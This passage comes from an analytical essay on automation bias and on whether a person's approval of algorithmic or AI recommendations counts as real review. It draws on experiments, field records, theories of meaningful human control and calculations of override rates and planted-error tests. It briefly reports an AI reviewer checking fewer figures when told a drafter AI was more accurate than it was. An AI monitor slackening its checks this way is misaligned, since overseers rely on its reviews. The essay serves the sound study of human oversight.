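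Readers handled false alarms much better. They correctly cleared 39 percent of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, compared with 21 percent without the tool. The harm to these readers' accuracy came from cases the tool failed to mark. Requiring a person to approve each warning would not have helped, because the tool gave no warning in those cases.

### Doctors and caseworkers with language models

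Chatbots built on large language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

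Those doctors scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for doctors who received error-free recommendations. Participants could choose whether to use the chatbot, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with correct advice, but not whether they do worse with a flawed chatbot than with none.

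In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer of a language model called CORA with the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

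When a doctor was right and CORA was wrong, doctors who thought none of CORA's cited sources supported its answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Doctors who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23.

This bears on the fourth criterion in US device law. Checking clearly helped when the sources didn't support the answer. But a source can seem to support a wrong answer, and reading it may then make a doctor more willing to accept the mistake. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign persuasive citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Still, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two other experiments with similar findings. In one, visual explanations failed to remove the harm from biased AI advice. In the other, explanations made doctors agree more with diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors.

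*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest comparable experiment on public services. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food assistance but don't decide who receives it. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked without a chatbot and got 49 percent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers varied its accuracy from 53 to 100 percent.

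Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots got 76 percent right. To see what wrong suggestions did, Gosciak and colleagues looked at 35 questions on which the control group scored 38 percent. A correct suggestion raised that score to 73 percent, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 points. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, cutting accuracy by about two-thirds on questions that most caseworkers could have answered without help.

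Yet caseworkers also left a lot of good advice unused. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65 percent of hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". Both problems seem to arise because caseworkers couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, and they reported following about 70 percent of suggestions whatever its quality. Someone who agrees at a fixed rate will accept many wrong suggestions from a poor system and reject many correct ones from a good system.

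The errors in these experiments came from planted suggestions or older models. A more accurate model would give people wrong answers less often, but it wouldn't necessarily change how they respond to them.

### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants answered, received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Three years later, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

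The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of the analysed trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. These were easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Both percentages are out of all analysed trials, including those where the AI was right. For trials where the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for the cadets.

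Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, each in about 45 percent of the same trials. Much of this may be ordinary confidence in a first answer rather than distrust of AI, but the public had little reason for confidence, since they had got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing between two options.

The difference between the groups, which remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores and knowledge of AI, suggests that military training may help. But cadets identifying ten aircraft in a survey are in a very different position from officers who must approve hundreds of real targets, as with Lavender in Gaza.

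### Selective deference

Three experiments in the Netherlands found no automation bias in public decisions. Participants saw a prediction that contradicted other evidence, such as a forecast that a teacher would perform badly, and were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants drawn from the public followed low predictions more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this ethnic pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits had made officials more alert.

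These experiments are a stricter test of automation bias than the ones with radiologists, because they measure only how much more people defer to an algorithm than to a human expert. People who deferred heavily to both would show no bias, though the distinction matters little to an applicant whose file nobody examines.

A related experiment with Dutch police officers tested a mock system for predicting crime. According to *‘Just like I thought’*, officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Officers who work this way can correct some of a system's mistakes, but they are less likely to accept its recommendations when their own intuition is wrong. Their approval also adds no protection against a prejudice they share with the software.

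In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line public staff about the algorithmic tools they used. Most combined the tool with their own judgment, some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. Interviews may understate deference, since people rarely say they rubber-stamp a tool's output, and someone who overlooks evidence contradicting the tool doesn't know they did.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a contrary result from a trial in real clinics. Researchers compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers conclude that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. That seems fair, though the researchers planted no errors, and the notes would also look alike if the chatbot had suggested what the doctors would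 have written anyway.

### People with AI against the better of the two

A reviewer who catches some of the software's errors can still make the results worse overall. Suppose the software is right in 95 of 100 cases. If the reviewer corrects two of its five mistakes but overturns four of its correct answers, only 93 cases end up right.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared the combination with whichever did better alone. If people score 70, the AI scores 80 and the combination scores 76, the combination does worse by this measure, even though it improves on people alone.

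On average, combinations of humans and AI performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combinations showed losses on tasks that involved making decisions and significantly greater gains on tasks that involved creating content. They gained where people outperformed the AI and lost where the AI outperformed people. MIT Sloan also reports that the combinations outperformed people working alone.

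So the case for decision support depends on what it replaces. A clerk with software will usually make better decisions than a clerk without it, but adding a clerk to software that could act by itself may lower average accuracy if the software is already better than the clerk. Average accuracy does not account for how serious each error is, which can be what a lawmaker cares about most. A reviewer who wrongly overturns a few answers without causing harm, but stops one disastrous error, may still be worth having. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn of possible publication bias.

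Newer trials with doctors fit the pattern fairly well. In a 2024 trial, access to the language model GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In two later trials, AI improved doctors' results, but doctors with AI didn't reliably outperform the AI alone. *AI Consilium* summarises all three.

Berger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) dispute the pessimistic reading in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, arguing that the average came out negative because researchers had paid too little attention to how people learn. This is plausible, since people who never find out whether the advice was right can't learn when to trust it. But many real reviewers don't find out either. For example, a clerk who refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

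### Records from real work

When researchers plant errors, they know which advice was wrong. Employers usually know what their staff approved, but they know much less often whether the staff were right to approve it.

From 2014, job centres in Poland used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Clerks cited lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the score was objective. Such a low rate strongly suggests that clerks accepted profiles without properly checking them, but proving this would require knowing how many profiles were wrong. Clerks may also have avoided a bad profile by adjusting the answers they entered, which wouldn't count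 as an override.

The US health insurer Cigna used software to find claims in which the test or treatment didn't match its list for the patient's diagnosis. Its doctors then signed the denials in batches. ProPublica, a US news organisation, reported in 2023 that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process applied to routine, low-cost claims and took place after patients had received care. No doctor can examine a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so these figures establish that nobody reviewed the individual cases. They don't show how many denials were wrong. They also aren't good evidence of automation bias, because a doctor who signs a batch may just be following the company's procedure rather than trusting the software.

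By contrast, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that child welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect, and they see a score from 1 to 20 for each report. A technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores, which the researchers recalculated. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's records.

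This is probably the best field evidence that reviewers can catch a machine's mistakes, because the researchers could identify which scores were wrong. But the recalculated score is only what the system should have displayed, not a measure of whether a child was in danger, so the record can't show that the overrides led to better decisions. The evidence also comes from one county whose screeners had other information at hand.

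Judges often depart from risk scores too. Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that the change at first led to somewhat more releases, but judges drifted back towards their old habits within a few years. The economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. High override rates therefore don't prove careful review. Researchers also can't tell from the records which overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

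AI coding agents, which write and run software, now produce approval records on a much larger scale. By default, many of them ask permission before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests. It also found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. With experience, users appear to move from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop").

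Users approved 93 percent of requests, probably some of them without checking. But many requests are harmless, such as running a test, and a careful user would approve nearly all of those. The approval rate would be more informative if Anthropic also reported how often users approved requests they should have refused.

### What raises and lowers deference

The screeners in Allegheny County could check the score against facts they already had, which may be the most important condition. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. Cigna's doctors and Poland's clerks also had access to other information, but apparently little time or encouragement to use it.

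People also seem to defer more to reliable systems. This is awkward for regulators because reviewers may give the least scrutiny to the systems that pass the strictest tests before sale.

Expertise in a task generally protects people from automation bias, but the degree of protection varies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. In cases where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 after seeing the alarm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times, but those in the mammography experiment were much easier to mislead.

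Knowledge of AI has a less regular effect. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers on an AI's advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. These rates include changes from wrong to right, so they measure willingness to follow AI rather than automation bias itself. In some experiments, errors fell after training or when warning signals appeared beside doubtful recommendations, the latter as in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

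Experimental evidence on whether time pressure causes automation bias is mixed, though the FDA treats it as a cause. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes 560 assessments in which pathology experts estimated a percentage from tissue images with an AI's help. In 38 of them, about 7 percent, wrong advice led the experts to abandon a correct judgment. The rate was the same with and without time pressure, though the experts' estimates seemed to be further off when they had to hurry. The experts made their own estimate before they saw the AI's, which a hurried clinician may not do.

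Adding a second person may not help either. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with the co-pilot also responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. This supports the Amsterdam court's doubts about Uber's two reviewers. It is less relevant to the AI Act's rule on biometric matches, which requires two people to verify a match separately, because the students shared a screen.

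Making people accountable has less effect than one might expect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights and told some of them that they would be held accountable, which made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful pilots to begin with. Either way, an employer who names a clerk as responsible for each refusal can't assume that the clerk will open more files.

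## When approving a recommendation counts as deciding

An employer can name a clerk as the person who decides on each loan, but that doesn't by itself make the clerk's approval a decision. One test is whether the clerk would reject a recommendation that the file contradicts. Suppose the software recommends refusal although the payslips show that the applicant can easily repay. A clerk who would approve that recommendation is only signing, even if the refusal in today's file happens to be correct.

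A single approval can't show whether the reviewer made a decision, so lawmakers usually ask about the reviewer's circumstances. Under data protection guidance, the reviewer needs authority, competence, information and time. A clerk who fears a supervisor might have all four and still be unwilling to disagree with the software, which suggests that willingness should be a fifth condition.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) group similar conditions differently in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that people oversee a system effectively if they can change what happens, know enough about the situation, control their own actions and want to do the job properly. Formal authority isn't enough if it gives the person only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. They don't list competence separately because it roughly means knowing what to do and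 being able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. Time matters mainly because people need it to understand a case. A factory worker who hits a stop button in a split second to save a colleague can still be effective, so no fixed amount of time distinguishes making a decision from merely signing off on one.

### Three clerks with the same record

Suppose three clerks at the bank each receive 300 recommended refusals in a month and approve them all. Ines reads every file and agrees each time because the software is right each time. Paul has the same training and plenty of time, but never opens a file. Leyla reads every file and notices several mistakes, but her manager cut the pay of the last clerk who overrode the software, so she approves the mistakes too.

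Ines is deciding, since she would reject a wrong refusal if she saw one, but neither she nor the bank has ever seen her do it. People also miss things more often when those things are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this in trained radiologists and airport screeners. If the software makes its first mistake after a year, Ines may overlook it.

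Authority, competence, information and time give a reviewer the opportunity to decide. Paul has all four, but he doesn't decide anything about any applicant. Something similar can happen in court. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a filing that cited legal cases that didn't exist. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court caught the false citations, and the court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated. The lawyer and the judge had the training to check the citations and could presumably have looked them up.

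Paul is still responsible for the refusals. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin and can't then blame the coin. A person can therefore be responsible for a result without having judged the case. Sterz and colleagues allow for this by defining effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions, and Paul has only the responsibility.

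Whether Leyla is deciding depends on how severe the penalty for overriding the software is. If she had to fill in a form, she would probably still correct an obvious mistake but might sign off on a doubtful one. She would then be deciding only the obvious cases. Sterz and colleagues warn that even a duty to file a report can discourage people from overriding a system. If she expected to lose her job for overriding it, she might sign everything. The theory of responsibility that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on treats coercive threats as an excuse, so much of the responsibility would pass to the manager who made the threat.

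Taking away someone's choice may also affect how they see their role. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This finding is about their feelings, so it doesn't show they paid less attention.

The bank can't solve these problems with a single remedy. More time and better training wouldn't help Paul, who already has both, or Leyla, who already finds the mistakes but needs her manager to withdraw the penalty.

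### Quasi-automation

Ben Wagner, a researcher on technology policy, calls an arrangement like Paul's "quasi-automation". *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) defines this as including people as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise fully automated system. One of his examples is software that uses booking records and social media data to pick out air passengers for police searches. Officers can in theory ignore its suggestions, but Wagner thinks they are highly unlikely to, partly because police forces use each search to test whether the software targets the right people. The officer is then liable for a search that the software has in effect chosen.

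Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation: the person has little time, is poorly qualified for the task, faces heavy personal liability, has little support, has incomplete information, must adapt to the system, or rarely disagrees with it. In a later article, Wagner et al. (2025) also consider which options the person gets. This would matter if, for example, a clerk's screen never offered the option to lend.

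Wagner includes heavy liability because an organisation may employ someone mainly to take the blame, as a "moral crumple zone". Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe the opposite tactic, "agency laundering", in which people use a technology to obscure their own responsibility. Leyla's bank could do both by telling applicants that the computer refused them and telling a court that Leyla did.

Rare disagreement is the weakest of the seven signs, because how often a reviewer should disagree depends on how often the software is wrong. Wagner says that a person who very rarely disagrees with a machine probably has too little agency. That would count against Ines as much as Paul, though Wagner could fairly reply that software as good as hers is unusual.

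### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, and they judge a whole system of people and machines rather than one reviewer's job.

The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons for acting, so that it would behave differently if these were different. They illustrate it with software that distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Loan software could succeed in the same way. Suppose it refuses everyone who sends no payslips, and for a year the only applicants who send none can't repay. Every refusal that year is correct, but the software would also refuse a prosperous freelancer who has no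 payslips and could repay.

The other condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and recognise that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The software's supplier might know it judges freelancers badly but assume the bank will deal with them, while the bank's manager accepts responsibility but believes the software works for everyone. Neither would meet the whole condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

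Their conditions don't require a person to approve each case. Software that refused applicants by itself could be under meaningful human control if it responded to the right reasons and a manager understood it and answered for it. Yet nobody would have decided about the particular applicant, which is the concern of Article 22 of the GDPR. Wagner's signs are closer to that concern because they describe the reviewer's position. But tracking can also apply to a single reviewer, whose answer should change when the relevant facts in the file change. Ines's answer would change and Paul's would not. Leyla's judgment would change, but her signature would not.

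### When review reduces errors

A clerk who decides every case can still make the results worse. Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. If the reviewer replaces every error they catch with the right answer, the number of errors per case after review is

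*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers errors the reviewer misses, and the second covers errors the reviewer adds. In 1,000 cases with *e* = 5 percent, *d* = 30 percent and *f* = 2 percent, the software gets 50 wrong. The reviewer catches 15 and misses 35, but also overturns 19 of the 950 correct outputs. That leaves 54 errors, compared with 50 without review.

Review reduces errors only if the result is smaller than *e*. Subtracting *e* from both sides gives

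*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*, or *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

With 5 percent of outputs wrong, the right-hand side is 95/5, or 19. The reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. At *f* = 2 percent, the reviewer must catch more than 38 percent of the errors.

The requirement becomes harder to meet as the software improves. If only 1 percent of outputs are wrong, the ratio has to exceed 99. A reviewer who overrides 2 percent of correct outputs can't reach that ratio even by catching every error, because in 1,000 cases they would fix 10 and spoil about 20.

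This calculation counts every error equally. In the first example, the reviewer fixes 15 errors and adds 19. Ignoring the clerk's wages, review is still worthwhile if fixing an error does more than about 1.3 times as much good as adding one does harm.

The value of *d* can also depend on what the reviewer is told about the drafter's accuracy. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested an AI reviewer that checked figures in briefs drafted by another AI. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made mistakes a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5 percent. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, but a bank that exaggerates its software's accuracy to its clerks may be lowering *d*.

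### What an override rate can prove

The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer overrides 0.5 percent. Even if all five overrides were right, 45 of the 50 errors went through. In general, the share of errors caught can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate, which is 10 percent here. A low override rate can therefore prove that review failed if the error rate is known.

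A higher override rate doesn't prove that review worked. The clerk in the earlier example overrode 34 cases in 1,000, but overrides at the same rate could have led to very different results.

| Which outputs the clerk overrode | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 wrong ones | 34 | 0 | 16 |
| 15 wrong ones and 19 correct ones | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| 34 correct ones | 0 | 34 | 84 |

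A high agreement rate does not by itself show how many of the software's mistakes a clerk catches. A clerk who agrees 99.5 percent of the time may have caught every mistake if the software errs in 0.5 percent of cases, but at most a tenth of them if it errs in 5 percent. Clerks in Polish job centres overrode 0.58 percent of the software's profiles. If 5 percent of the profiles were wrong, the clerks missed at least 88 percent of the errors, but nobody has established how many were wrong.

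To estimate the error rate, the bank could have an auditor decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the software's recommendation or the clerk's answer. Otherwise the auditor might follow the software too.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes measures of oversight for AI in software security, holds that a person who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing. This is true over enough cases but can be unfair to someone who has reviewed only a few. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a clerk who reviews 200 has about an 82 percent chance of seeing no errors.

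### Review time

Lijo models checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error rises with time but each extra minute adds less. If an error takes *k* minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is 1 − exp(−*t*/*k*). If *k* is five minutes, a clerk who spends 20 seconds on a file would find about 6 percent of the errors, and one who spends five minutes would find 63 percent.

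This gives a rough idea of a reasonable workload. In the loan example, if *f* stayed at 2 percent, the clerk would have to spend about 2.4 minutes on each file to catch the 38 percent needed to break even, or 12 hours for 300 files. If the screen showed each payslip beside the figure taken from it, and this cut the average search to one minute, the clerk would need less than two and a half hours. Real clerks don't search this steadily, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures.

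But better screens don't always deliver this gain. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that set out the task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. Short review times and confident reviewers are therefore not good evidence of better review.

A very short recorded time can rule out review, as Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim did. A long time is much weaker evidence that the clerk reviewed the file, because it may have been open while the clerk was doing something else.

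### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A more direct test is to plant wrong recommendations among real ones and count how many the reviewer rejects. Suppose the bank plants 60 and Ines catches them all. Her true miss rate may still be above zero, because she could have been lucky. If she missed 5 percent of errors in the long run, she would have a 4.6 percent chance of catching all 60. With a higher miss rate, a perfect score would be even less likely. At 95 percent confidence, the highest miss rate consistent with *n* catches out of *n* is

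1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a reviewer catches all 60 planted errors, the bank can be 95 percent confident that the reviewer's miss rate is no more than 4.9 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of planted errors gives nearly the same answer. If the reviewer catches all of only 10 planted errors, the miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the same confidence level. To show that a reviewer misses less than 1 percent, the bank would need 299 planted errors without a miss.

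Lijo applies the same formula to the software. If an independent auditor confirmed that all 300 of Ines's recommendations were right, the software could still be wrong in up to 1 percent of cases, so a month's record can't show that it is always right.

Planted errors measure only *d*. A clerk who rejected everything would catch all 60, so the bank must also check how many correct recommendations the clerk overrides.

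Planted errors also don't always resemble real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness, and Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

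Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Becker and colleagues asked students to search for rare letters on a screen and added trials containing a known target. In one experiment, 80 percent of these planted targets were the same letter. Students then found that letter in 78.9 percent of the ordinary trials where it appeared, up from 70.5 percent. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could be chance. A bank that planted mostly forged payslips might therefore make its clerks better at spotting forged payslips and overestimate how well they spot other errors.

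### Planting errors in live cases

Airports already test their baggage screeners this way. Software adds an image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and tells screeners it was a test as soon as they spot it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the system and use it to identify weak screeners, although some of the images look unrealistic. Missing a test image does the passenger little harm, because the weapon isn't really in the bag.

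A planted loan refusal is riskier because a real applicant may lose the loan if the clerk misses it. The bank could hold back all letters until the evening and restore the correct result in the planted cases, but a fault in that step would harm someone who never agreed to take part. Using invented applicants avoids this problem, provided clerks can't tell their files from real ones. In a hospital, holding back decisions even briefly could hurt a patient. A false target in a live military queue could get people killed if the safeguard failed, so tests of targeting staff belong in exercises.

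The test also deceives the clerks. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information as one way to make sure human input is meaningful. An employer can tell staff that such tests take place without saying which cases are false. If it docks clerks' pay for every planted error they miss but not for overturning a correct output, they have a reason to override more often, which raises *f* and can leave more errors than before.

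### Cases with no known right answer

In many cases, such as refused loans, nobody can say afterwards what the right decision was. Two careful officials may disagree about whether a family's hardship justifies extra help. The error formula still applies in principle, but nobody can fill in the values of *e*, *d* or *f*.

As a partial substitute, reviewers can record a judgment before they see the recommendation, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists as a condition of effective oversight. The employer can then count how often they disagreed with the software and how often they switched to its answer. A reviewer who disagreed in 40 cases and switched in all 40 is probably deferring to the software. If they switched in only 15, they showed some independence, but the record doesn't show whose answers were better.

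The facts behind a decision are often easier to check than the decision itself. An employer could test its reviewers by planting a recommendation that cites a different income from the one on the payslip, or that relies on another applicant's file. Any reviewer who examined the case should notice the error, whatever outcome they favor.

The tracking condition suggests another test. The bank could give a clerk two invented files that are identical except that one applicant earns twice as much, with a recommendation to refuse both. The clerk might reasonably refuse both, so one pair proves little. But if the clerk gives both files the same answer in each of 50 such pairs, including many where the higher income ought to make a difference, the clerk's approvals don't depend on what is in the files.

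## The argument that the distinction fails, premise by premise

Few laws that give weight to a person's approval require a test of whether that person would catch a mistake. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, thinks such policies rest on an unexamined assumption. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, read 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that cover public bodies' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasise that a person keeps the discretion to depart from its output, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds that all three approaches expect oversight that most research suggests people can't provide, and that they make faulty software look safe enough to adopt.

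This critique supports an argument with four premises:

1. The law regulates advice more lightly because a person checks it before it takes effect.
2. People often don't check it effectively.
3. No practicable measure makes them check it reliably.
4. A legal distinction should not rest on a reason that commonly fails.

If all four premises are true, the fact that a person checks advice does not justify regulating it more lightly. Lawmakers could still have other reasons for a lighter rule. The argument also does not settle whether they should tighten the rules for advice or relax the rules for software that acts, though Green would require public bodies to justify an algorithm publicly before using it.

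### Other reasons for a lighter rule

Human checking explains some of the lighter rules better than others. Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying when a clerk genuinely reviews the case, and US device law exempts some software because a doctor can check the reasons for its recommendations. The argument has little force against EU trading rules, under which a trader's click doesn't change how the system is regulated, or against the AI Act, which classes most of the advisory systems on its list as high-risk anyway.

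One reason for regulating advisory AI lightly holds even if people don't check its advice carefully. If a clerk must approve each refusal, faulty software can harm only a limited number of applicants in a day. But a cap on daily refusals would also limit the harm, without needing a clerk.

Responsibility is a more serious alternative. If a named clerk is responsible for every refusal, an applicant can complain about that clerk and a court can question them. The bank can discipline a clerk who approves refusals without reading the files, and the rule for the software can stay as it is.

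Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives the main reason to doubt this. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and that this protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. A clogged pipe had also caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. News reports mainly blamed the operators.

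In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot could not work without them, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while trying to fly it themselves. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the sensor reading and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but US news coverage focused on the pilots. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this.

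A clerk whose screen hides the payslips could be in a similar position. Blaming that clerk is unfair, so a law that relies on responsibility has to make sure that reviewers have the information, time and power to reach a different result, but not that they use them. A clerk who had plenty of time and never opened a file deserves the blame. Responsibility can therefore support a rule like the one in US device law, which requires only that a professional be able to check. Holding the clerk responsible does less for the applicant, who may never find out about the mistake.

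Elish's cases are also limited as evidence because they cover how the public and the press assign blame, mainly in the United States, and leave legal liability aside. Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands quickly. Its display wrongly indicated that it had not delivered the dose, and the lawsuits that followed were against the manufacturer. A loan clerk who has the whole file is more exposed to blame than those technicians were, because it is easy to say afterwards that the clerk should have noticed the problem.

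### Where people fail to check, and where they don't

Radiologists, caseworkers and students in simulated flights have followed wrong advice that they could have rejected. Green adds that London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

Such failures are common but far from universal. Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, an exception that Green acknowledges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, it is also unclear whether any of the proposed causes has a consistent effect. So nobody can yet predict from a description of an office how many mistakes its reviewers will miss.

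*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) concludes that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Three experts graded 280 runs of such research without knowing which set-up had produced each one. In one set-up, a lead researcher could refuse to approve the result, and a refusal because of a design flaw counted as a success. The conclusion may well be right for a specialist who decides whether one study is fit to publish, but a clerk with 300 files to finish by evening has a much harder job.

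The evidence also covers a narrow range of work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical studies are controlled experiments with rather artificial checking tasks. Their subjects include many doctors and students but few loan clerks or traders, and officers who approve targets in combat are very hard to study. Even for doctors, the figures may not apply to ordinary work. The simulated AI in the mammography experiment was wrong far more often than a product that errs once in 100 cases. Radiologists might trust such a product more and catch a smaller share of its mistakes, though it would make far fewer.

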